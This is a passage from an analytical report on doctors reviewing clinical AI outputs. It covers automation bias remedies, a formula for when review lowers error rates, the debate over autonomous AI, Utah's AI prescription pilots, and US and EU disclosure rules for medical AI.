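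In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after working out their own answers to written cases. Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the proposed next steps. Physicians averaged 75% without AI, 82% when they consulted it second and 85% when they consulted it first. The difference between consulting it first and second was not significant overall, but physicians who consulted it first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

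The researchers didn't plant any errors, so the trial is better evidence of the drawbacks of going first than of its benefits. Going first also took 57 seconds longer per case, though that difference could be due to chance. The difference was 92 seconds after the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions.

However, the physicians who went first pasted their answers into the chat, and the AI tended to repeat them. In 48% of a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen a physician's answer. The researchers had told the model to analyse the case by itself before considering the physician's view, but the instruction evidently failed. A list that repeats the physician's diagnoses is of very little use as a check on them. Software that withholds the physician's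 answer until the model has finished its own analysis should prevent this repetition.

Doctors can still rely too heavily on AI when they read the images themselves first. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents graded mammograms and then saw the AI's assessment. When they changed a grade, it was often because the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than themselves.

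### What training can be shown to do

Almost everybody recommends training as a remedy. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, a 2026 article about breast imaging, proposes education in AI and cognitive biases, along with practice in simulations. It also supports a scheme in which senior residents present selected mistakes to junior ones. The pathology study that encouraged confidence scores recommends teaching trainees about AI's limits early. These proposals are sensible, but neither article tested them.

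Qazi and colleagues' trial of trained physicians had no untrained group, so we can't tell from it whether training helps doctors catch errors. Physicians in Everett and colleagues' study benefited from AI, while those in an earlier trial with the same cases did not benefit significantly. Only 8% of Everett's physicians were new to generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. But Everett's physicians also had a purpose-built tool, so we can't separate the effect of experience from that of the tool.

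In the second experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, withholding a prediction raised the rate of missed treatments by only 2 points among clinicians who had used decision-support software at work, compared with 13 points among the rest. The experienced clinicians may have learned that a missing prediction does not mean that nothing is wrong. However, their group was older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference for significance. Experience with such software also helped much less when clinicians were shown a wrong prediction, which lowered treatment accuracy by 9 points in the experienced group and 12 points in the other.

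None of these studies randomly assigned doctors to training or no training and then tested both groups on right and wrong outputs. Such a trial would be fairly easy to run. It should retest the doctors some months later to see whether the effect lasts, and compare general lessons about automation bias with lessons about a particular tool. For example, a radiologist who had learned how the Swiss program performed on the Philips machine would know which all-clears to distrust.

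### How the remedies compare

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they help doctors catch errors.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding doubtful outputs | Trial with 259 clinicians; most of the lost diagnostic accuracy came back, but the system knew which outputs were wrong | Doctors miss treatments, and lose correct outputs that the software is unsure about |
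| Deciding before looking | Several small experiments with conflicting results | Up to about 90 seconds a case, and less use of good advice |
| Explanations | Trial with 457 clinicians; small gain that may be chance | Wrong answers become more persuasive, at least to people without medical training |
| Confidence scores | Indirect evidence only | Someone has to check the scores against local results |
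| Training | No controlled comparison | Doctors' time, 20 hours each in Qazi and colleagues' trial |

Explanations rank third despite having had the largest trial, because that trial is mainly evidence that heat maps have little effect. Withholding has the strongest evidence but is the hardest to implement, because it requires software that can detect its own errors.

For most hospitals, having doctors decide before they see the software's output is therefore the more realistic choice, particularly where the main danger is missing a disease. It is the only one of the five options that ensures somebody has searched the whole image before seeing a reassuring result from the software. It suits image reading better than risk scores, where the doctor may have little to base a first judgement on. Hospitals often buy the software to shorten readings, but they will save less time if a radiologist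 has to finish each one unaided.

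## Are patients better off when a doctor reviews the output?

A doctor who catches some of the software's errors can still leave patients worse off overall, because the same doctor will sometimes override an output that was right. Whether review helps patients depends on how often the software is wrong and how well the doctor can tell its wrong outputs from its right ones.

### When review lowers the error rate

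Suppose the AI errs in a share e of cases. The doctor corrects a share d of those errors and wrongly overrides a share f of the correct outputs. The errors that remain are the ones the doctor failed to correct plus the ones the doctor introduced:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without review the error rate is simply e, so review helps only if:

e·d > (1 − e)·f

Suppose an AI errs in 5% of cases, and a doctor corrects 30% of its errors but overrides 2% of its correct outputs. Out of 1,000 patients, the AI gets 50 wrong and the doctor corrects 15 of those. But the doctor also overrides 19 of the 950 correct outputs, so 54 patients get a wrong answer. The error rate rises from 5% to 5.4%, even though the doctor is fifteen times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. For review to reduce errors here, the doctor would have to be more than nineteen times as likely.

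The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves, because the doctor has fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to change to wrong ones. The table assumes that the doctor fixes 30% of the errors at every level of AI accuracy.

| AI's error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 patients | Share of correct outputs the doctor can override before review does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 7.5% |
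| 10% | 30 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 15 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 3 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.03% |

The 30% is probably too high for the lower rows, because a better AI may err mainly on cases that doctors also find hard, as the lung pathology program did.

A doctor who accepts every output leaves the AI's error rate unchanged. In experiments with planted errors, researchers found that doctors deferred to the AI. Such deference makes review useless but not harmful, because review adds errors only when doctors override correct outputs.

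The formula also gives every error equal weight, but patients would not. If the 15 corrected errors were missed cancers and the 19 new ones were unnecessary ultrasounds, most people would accept the trade. A hospital can allow for this by multiplying each side of the condition by the harm that one error of that kind does.

### What happens when doctors and AI work together

A 2025 review by Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, clinicians generally did better with AI than without it, but teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) quotes a blunter conclusion, that the teams "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor surpassed the better of the clinician and the AI.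 Most studies test whether AI improves the doctor's performance, and it usually does. But a hospital deciding whether to keep the review step needs to know whether a doctor's review improves on the AI alone, and Liu and colleagues found no sign that it does on average.

They also found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either handed the case to the other. This is in tension with the advice to decide before looking at the AI's output. The likely reason is that following an AI that is usually right raises average accuracy, while deciding first is meant to protect patients when the AI is wrong.

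Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, looked at 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding people lowered its performance by 0.54 standard deviations.

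Vaccaro and colleagues contrast two tasks studied by one research group. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors it made. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

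Many of the participants were students or paid online workers, so doctors may do better. The experiments also predate July 2023. AI has improved a great deal since then, so human involvement presumably now lowers performance on more tasks.

The lung pathology experiment suggests that even trained specialists can make a program's answers less accurate by reviewing them. The pathologists did better with the program than without it, but on these slides the program alone was wrong in only 2.3% of readings. Even if all the pathologists had gained as much from it as the junior ones did, they would still have been wrong about 4.5% of the time, roughly twice as often as the program.

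*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a survey of 140 studies, is more positive. Most of the studies reported benefits from human-AI teams, particularly in diagnosis. But they usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes, so they provide little evidence about whether the errors doctors corrected were the ones that mattered.

### Simulated patients

The widest published gap between AI and doctors comes from Microsoft. Its system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who ranks the possible diseases and another who argues against the leading diagnosis. A study in *Science* in October 2026 tested the system on 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as puzzles for physicians. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of them, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult textbooks and online references and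 22% for those who could not, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, it diagnosed 80% correctly and physicians 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. Each case opened with a few lines, such as a 29-year-old woman admitted with a sore throat and bleeding around her tonsils. The doctor or the AI then asked questions and ordered tests, and a second language model with access to the case file supplied the results. If the real patient had never had a test, this second model made up a plausible result. This format imitates diagnosis much better than a multiple-choice exam does, because choosing what to ask is a large part of the job.

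Every patient in those journal cases was ill, so the researchers couldn't measure how often the system would find a disease in a healthy person. In a clinic, where most people with a headache have nothing serious, that could be its most common mistake. The answers came in clinical language, so nobody had to get the facts from a frightened or confused patient. The physicians were generalists, 17 of the 21 in primary care, and in practice many would have referred such cases to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations.

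More importantly for the question of review, Microsoft compared the system with physicians working separately, so the results give the AI's error rate but not how often a reviewing doctor would correct the system or wrongly overrule it. The scores do show how often a doctor could do harm by overruling it. If the physicians and the system faced equally hard cases, the system was right and the physician wrong in at least 47% of them. Reviewing physicians who corrected 30% of the system's errors would still do more harm than good if they insisted on their own answer in more than about one in nine of the cases where only the system was right.

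In practice, reviewers might be more willing to change their minds, since they would see the test results and the system's reasons. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The study will add the ordinary patients missing from the earlier evidence, but it won't test review, because the physicians will make their own assessments instead of checking the system's.

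### Sharing the work in breast screening

Unlike the simulations, screening studies include large numbers of real women and record what happened to them. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Transpara software determined whether one or two radiologists read each exam. Sensitivity was higher than with standard double reading, and specificity was the same. This is strong evidence that software can take over part of the second radiologist's job. The trial didn't test whether software can also do the first radiologist's job, because a radiologist still read every exam.

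The German figures for Transpara suggest that what the remaining radiologist adds depends heavily on the score. About eleven in twelve of the top scores were false alarms. Review is almost bound to help when flags are wrong that often, and the panel dismissed most of them without missing any of the confirmed cancers.

Low scores are the opposite case. Among the 14,133 women who scored below 10, doctors found 13 cancers, so a low score was wrong about once in 1,090 exams, not counting any cancers that everybody missed. If a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall counted equally, even a radiologist who found all 13 cancers would do more harm than good by wrongly recalling more than 0.09% of the healthy women, and every radiologist would exceed that rate. But if radiologists wrongly recalled 1% of them, there would be about 11 unnecessary recalls for each cancer found, which a screening programme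 might well accept.

A hospital can have its doctors review only the kinds of cases where the software is often wrong or where its errors are most dangerous. Researchers have seldom tested this approach directly. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work between people and AI in advance, and the average gain was too uncertain to rely on.

A hospital that drops review for some outputs is also relying on the error rate to stay the same. Google's program was running at the two London screening services without influencing decisions when researchers found that its cut-offs were wrong. If it had been making the decisions, many women could have received unnecessary recall letters before anyone noticed.

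### Skills that fade

The share of errors that a doctor corrects can fall over time. AHRQ, the federal agency for research on healthcare quality, defines deskilling as a decline in a clinician's ability to do a task independently after long reliance on automation. Its example is a radiologist who gradually becomes less proficient at reading images without an algorithm. In radiology, this is still more a worry than a finding. In colonoscopy, Medical Economics notes that researchers have already documented a loss of skill among endoscopists who worked with software that marks possible polyps on the screen.

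The affected skill is finding abnormalities without help, which a reviewer needs when the software marks nothing. A modest loss of this skill could make review add more errors than it removes. In a variant of the earlier example, the AI still errs in 5% of cases, but a more careful doctor overrides only 1% of its correct outputs. If the doctor corrects 30% of the AI's errors, review lowers the error rate to about 4.5%. If reliance on the software halves the doctor's correction rate to 15%, review raises the error rate to 5.2%. This could happen without any change in the hospital's procedure or in who signs the reports.

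Doctors would lose their skill even faster if they stopped reviewing AI output, though critics of human review cite deskilling as a reason to let AI work alone, because the reviewer is getting worse while the software improves. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist who expects AI to work alone in parts of medicine, concedes that hospitals will need capable doctors when a power failure or cyberattack disables the computers. Radiologists who read each image before they see the AI's score at least keep practising, a benefit that short experiments can't measure.

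### The case for leaving the doctor out

The strongest published case against routine human review is an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* by Emanuel and three co-authors, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that autonomous AI will outperform AI-aided physicians at what they call cognitive medical tasks, which include taking a history, making a diagnosis and choosing tests. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" such areas by 2030.

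They argue first that language models already match or outperform doctors at these tasks. According to Medical Economics, they cite the earlier Microsoft results and a study in which OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internists did so in 15.9% of a subset. They also cite a study in which physicians preferred the way Google's AMIE took a history from simulated patients. One of their examples, a 2023 randomised trial, involved real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

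Second, they argue that adding a doctor to a better AI makes the results worse, relying on Vaccaro and colleagues and on the review of 52 studies. They blame deskilling and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from a machine even after learning that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of the studies on the subject found this aversion, and it was strongest among experts. They also point to chess, where teams of humans and computers were once the strongest players but by 2017 were losing to computers alone.

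In an interview reported in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel said that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce a mistake than to find one. The condition for useful review supports his claim. At that error rate, a doctor who catches 30% of the AI's errors will still introduce more errors than they fix if they override more than about one in 3,300 correct outputs.

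The arithmetic is hard to fault, but nobody has shown that the 99.9% figure holds for diagnosis in ordinary patients. The cardiologist Eric Topol replied that the studies the essay cites did not come from real-world medicine, so its claim "remains unproven". The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations, that a few recent studies still found doctors equal or better, and that language models can behave unpredictably when testers try to make them fail. It attributes the shortage of real trials partly to the lack of rules about liability, regulation and payment.

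The essay also claims slightly more than one of its main sources supports. Liu and colleagues found that teams did not outperform AI alone, not that they did worse. Only the broader meta-analysis found a loss, and many of its participants were not doctors. Algorithm aversion is also hard to reconcile with the mammography and pathology experiments, in which doctors accepted many wrong outputs. If doctors mostly defer to the AI, human review wastes their time but does little harm.

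Two of the four authors, Neal Khosla and his father Vinod, have money at stake. Neal runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. This is a reason to check their reading of the evidence, but it doesn't affect whether the condition for useful review is correct.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, gave a different reply. He asked whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine and said he didn't think so, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Practising doctors agree with him. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a survey in which 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. But Whyte's reply doesn't answer the essay's argument about accuracy. A doctor may do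 many things for a patient that software can't, and still make the diagnosis less accurate by second-guessing the AI.

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can beat doctors who are using the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, which contradicts a long-held belief in medical computing that a person with a computer will beat either alone. But it adds that these tasks, like licensing exams, don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. This middle position seems about right for language models. The case for less review is stronger for a narrow tool with a long local record, such as a screening program, because a hospital can measure the tool's error rate directly.

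### Fewer checks as the record grows

Utah is trying out a gradual reduction in physician review. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI writes initial prescriptions for acne, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

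A doctor who approves each of the AI's prescriptions in advance can change a correct one to a wrong one. Auditing prescriptions later avoids this risk, still measures how often the AI is wrong, and lets the company fix the problems it finds. However, a patient may already have used the wrong cream by the time anyone notices. This delay is usually tolerable for acne, but not for a missed cancer or a patient who can't breathe.

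The early stages are too short to rule out rare errors. If physicians find no serious mistake in 100 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, and after 500 patients it could be 0.6%. As a rule of thumb:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of patients checked without finding an error

Even this assumes that the physicians notice every mistake. If they noticed only 30% of them, finding no mistakes in 100 patients would be compatible with an error rate of about 10%. A better scheme would send some cases to a second doctor who hasn't seen the AI's decision, and follow the patients to see whether their skin improved.

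The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months and does not amount to a state endorsement. It bars the company, Nolla, from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs.

Doctors in Utah have resisted such experiments. An earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, lets AI renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board sent a letter urging the state to suspend it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, and the state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests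 AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that by October the state had added three more pilots, covering acne, further prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy.

### Context, consent and someone to answer

There are reasons to involve a doctor besides accuracy. The American Medical Association's framework for physicians in the age of AI, which Southwick quotes, refers to decisions that reflect each patient's "unique circumstances, preferences, and goals". Some of this is about accuracy, because a doctor who supplies facts the software lacks will lower the error rate, but the rest is about what to do once the diagnosis is right. For example, a frail woman of 88 with a small, slow-growing tumour may reasonably prefer to leave it alone, and no one could learn that from the diagnosis, however accurate it was.

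Consent to a biopsy also requires someone to explain what the procedure involves, how likely the software's flag is to be a false alarm, and what might happen if the patient waits. A doctor can do all this without reading the mammogram again, and the patient can refuse the biopsy even if the software is right. This is a good argument for involving a doctor, but it doesn't show that the doctor should be able to change the software's score.

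The last reason is that patients want somebody to answer for a mistake. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists accountability among the things people bring to a team, because an AI "cannot bear responsibility". Emanuel expects the public to forgive a death caused by a person more readily than one caused by a machine. But the doctor who reviewed the output need not be the one who answers for it. A hospital can answer for a tool it chose and tested, and Utah's agreement keeps Nolla responsible for its own tool.

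Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argues that relying on the doctor as a safeguard shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. His example is an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst when the software calls it highly suspicious. Accepting the output may mean a needless biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient, and living with the risk that the software was right. Doctors also have a legal reason to accept the output, since jurors in malpractice cases are hard on a doctor who dismissed a correct flag. This kind of review gives the patient someone to blame but doesn't necessarily improve her diagnosis.

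## What must developers disclose today?

A doctor who reviews an output depends on what the developer has disclosed about the software. In the United States, the main disclosure duties apply to software that counts as a medical device, because the FDA regulates its labelling. Some clinical decision support software falls outside that definition, and Congress based the distinction partly on whether a doctor can check the software's recommendations.

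### Software that a doctor can check

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software qualifies only if it meets all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
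2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let that professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

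The last criterion describes almost the same doctor as the learned-intermediary rule does. But it concerns what the developer intends, and the statute does not require evidence that doctors review anything. The FDA suggests only that some developers may need to test their software with users.

*Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance the FDA issued in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the statute in other ways. Exempt software should normally give the doctor options, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Fairly small changes to a program can make it one that the agency does intend to regulate.

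| Subject | Outside the FDA's focus | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Risk of future heart trouble, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same, but for the next 24 hours |
| Breast cancer | Advice on extra screening, from family history, earlier mammogram results and a genetic test result | Marks or scores on the mammogram itself |
| Lung transplant | Risk of death within 90 days or a year, for planning | Risk of death in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide urgent care |
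| Naming a disease | Possible diagnoses, from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | A definitive diagnosis from images or heart tracings |

The examples in the middle column must also meet the independent-review criterion. The exemption covers only recommendations to professionals, so software that advises patients or their carers doesn't qualify. A chatbot that suggests diagnoses may therefore escape device regulation if it is meant for doctors, but not if it is meant for patients.

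### What the doctor should be told

For the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that developers start by stating the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients. An age range would belong in the description of intended patients, and could have kept Joshua Sampson out of the heart-screening program.

Developers should identify the AI's inputs and explain how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be. Knowing the inputs helps doctors avoid counting the same fact twice.

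The agency also wants developers to explain in plain language how they built and tested the software. The explanation should name the general method, such as statistical modelling or machine learning, and describe the data so that a doctor can judge whether they represent the local patients. It should also include the results of validation studies and identify any groups in which the software's accuracy varies widely or is untested.

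These disclosures are the same for every patient, but the remaining one changes with each output. The software should show relevant information about the patient and what is unknown, such as missing or corrupted values. In one of the FDA's examples, software counts the daily steps of patients with chronic lung disease and suggests follow-up. It also shows the doctor how many days of data are missing and whether the measurements vary a lot. A doctor who sees that half the days are missing has good reason to discount the suggestion, even without knowing how the software calculated it.

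The FDA also gives an example of disclosure that falls short. A hypothetical program uses a woman's medical record and the radiologist's report to suggest what to do after her annual mammogram. Its developer discloses the program's purpose, its intended users and patients, and that it was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The agency would still treat the program as a device, because the doctor can't tell which facts the program takes from the record, whether the developer tested it on separate cases, or how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity. The program also doesn't show which variables most influenced its recommendation.

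### Images, emergencies and opaque models

Software that analyses medical images is a device no matter how much its developer discloses. ScreenPoint could publish everything it knows about Transpara, and the program would still fail the first criterion for exemption, so the question of independent review would not arise. The same is true of software that analyses pathology slides, photographs of skin, heart tracings or genetic sequences.

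This rule leaves a gap, though, because an exempt program may use the findings of an image-reading AI as long as it doesn't analyse the image itself. The FDA treats a summary of what authorised detection software found as medical information, just as it does a radiologist's report. If the image-reading AI marked a harmless shadow, the exempt program would treat the mark as a fact about the patient, and a doctor who checked only the exempt program's reasoning might not notice.

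Software for urgent decisions fails the independent-review criterion instead. The FDA thinks a doctor making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It also says automation bias increases with urgency. The experimental evidence for that increase is fairly limited, but the lack of time is enough for the software to fail the criterion. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, and so is software that uses a heart-failure patient's daily readings to predict a hospital admission.

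In Duffourc and Gerke's pneumonia example, the developer's defence rests on the physician's oversight. But the FDA would regulate this kind of software partly because it doubts that the physician has time to check the output, and a patient's lawyer could quote the agency against the developer in court. The court would not have to agree, since the agency was deciding which software to regulate, not whom a developer has to warn.

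For software that is neither urgent nor based on images, the FDA mostly asks for information about the model and does not ask developers to reveal its internal workings. Developers should describe their sources in plain language, even if the software is complex or proprietary. The developer of a neural network can state the inputs, training data and test results without knowing why a particular patient received a high score. An opaque risk score can therefore come closer to qualifying than the phrase "independently review the basis" suggests. But this information describes the basis of the software in general, not the basis of an individual patient's score.

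The mammogram example suggests the opposite, because there the FDA objected that the doctor could not see the key variables. The agency also says doctors benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient. It is unclear how much a developer must disclose. A list of the five most influential facts in the record might be enough, but for a complex model, Durán and Jongsma's objection to heat maps would usually apply to such a list too.

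### The label on a regulated device

Regulated software comes with labelling, most of it written for doctors. The federal regulation on prescription devices, 21 CFR 801.109, requires the maker to give practitioners the information they need to use a device safely, including its indications, hazards, contraindications and precautions.

Some kinds of AI have more specific rules. One regulation, 21 CFR 892.2090, covers radiology software that both detects and characterises suspicious lesions, as Transpara does. The labelling must describe the intended patients, the users and their training, how users should read the images, and the compatible imaging equipment. It must also warn of situations in which the software may fail. The developer must summarise the software's performance tests, with results broken down by relevant factors such as patient demographics, reader experience and equipment.

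These demanding requirements should, in principle, reveal a weakness like the one Blum and colleagues found on the Philips X-ray machine. But a breakdown is unreliable when it rests on few cases, and even their large study included few cancers from the Philips machine. The label also can't give the positive predictive value at a particular clinic.

In January 2025 the FDA published a draft guidance for AI devices generally, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommended that labelling disclose the use of AI, explain the model's inputs, outputs and degree of automation, and describe the data, performance and known limitations. Developers could put the main facts in a "model card", a short standard summary. The draft is not binding, but it shows what the agency thought a reasonably informative label would contain.

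### Thirty-one facts about a predictive tool

Since the start of 2025, a separate disclosure rule has covered hospitals' risk scores, whether or not the FDA regulates them. ONC, the federal health-technology office, certifies software for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programs. Healthcare Business Today's *Navigating The HTI-1 Final Rule* reports that 78% of office-based physicians and more than 96% of hospitals use certified software.

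The HTI-1 rule required companies that supplied a predictive tool as part of their certified software to give users 31 facts about it, known as source attributes. The rule covered tools that "derive relationships from training or example data", according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), which included most machine learning. The main attributes, listed in Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), covered who built and funded the tool, what it was for, which patients it suited, its known risks, what data it had learned from, how well it performed and how the developer planned to maintain it. Developers also had to manage the risks of their tools and keep the information up to date.

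At the end of 2025, the office proposed abolishing these requirements in a proposal known as HTI-5. ONC's summary, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, lists 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria for removal and seven for revision. One revision would "fully remove" what the office called the AI model card. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's wish to deregulate AI as reasons.

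The office released the final HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*. The old requirements formally remain in force until then. The final rule removes 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34, but the office kept its proposed cuts to the AI requirements. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule removes the source attributes, the risk-management requirement and the duty to keep both under review. The $1.55 billion in the title is the estimated saving from the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost.

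The office's main argument was that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients. That is plausible, since doctors don't always read drug labels, as the Lialda case showed. It is a good reason to stop showing the cards to busy clinicians, but a weaker reason to stop producing them, because clinicians were never the only readers. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some made this point. A hospital's purchasing and safety teams could use the attributes to decide whether to switch a tool on, and later to compare its performance with the developer's promises. Justice Owens relied on similar reasoning in *Taylor*, the surgical robot case.

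The office also argued that the safety of algorithms falls to the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Nonalgorithmic replies that many tools inside the record fall outside FDA review, so only the discrimination rule covers them. This slightly overstates the gap, because a developer that wants an exemption from FDA review still has to let doctors review the basis of a recommendation, and the FDA's list for that purpose overlaps heavily with the source attributes. A sepsis alarm, which Nonalgorithmic gives as an example of a tool with a card, also doesn't qualify for the exemption.

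But the FDA does not review exempt software before it goes on sale, so a hospital may be the first to notice that the information is missing. The discrimination rule doesn't solve this problem, because it places duties on hospitals and other providers, not on developers as such. It also concerns bias, and a tool can be equally inaccurate for everyone. Losing the upkeep duty may matter more than losing the card, because no federal certification rule will now require the developer to keep monitoring a tool's accuracy.

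### Europe's duties, and their later dates

The European Union's AI Act imposes broader duties on systems it calls high-risk. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess it before sale. European device law requires such an assessment for most diagnostic software.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm and the measures for human oversight. They must also cover maintenance and, where appropriate, performance in particular groups of people. Developers must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", so an opaque system can comply. The information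 goes to the deployer, usually the hospital, which then has to pass it on to doctors.

Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The person must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Lawmakers presumably assumed that awareness helps, though there is little evidence that it does.

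Article 26 requires the hospital to use the system according to the instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The hospital must also monitor the system, tell the developer about risks and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. A hospital would not satisfy this article by assigning oversight to a doctor who had neither the time nor the authority to disagree with the software, however good the instructions were.

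None of these three articles applies to diagnostic devices yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to medical devices because they are high-risk under Annex I, the Act's list of product laws. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in Annex III, including the triage of emergency patients, so some hospital software may have to comply by then.

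The later date may matter less because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act's Annex I where most of the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. Developers must already follow the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires instructions that cover a device's purpose, intended patients and users, performance and remaining risks.

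### What developers publish

Several research groups have checked how much of this information is public. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the FDA's public summaries for 692 devices. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the validation studies, and 81.6% did not give their ages. Only 46.1% included detailed performance results. A radiologist checking whether a tool had been tested on patients like hers would usually not have found the answer in these summaries.

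These percentages describe public summaries, not the labelling that comes with the product. A hospital that has bought a tool may have a manual that contains much more, but hospitals still choosing between tools may not have it, and patients and outside researchers won't.

In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) scored the public documentation of 14 certified radiology products in Europe against a list of transparency questions. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%, so even the best product left more than a third of the list unanswered. The documentation was particularly poor on training data and on limits to the product's use. The sample is small, and the scores depend on which questions the researchers chose.

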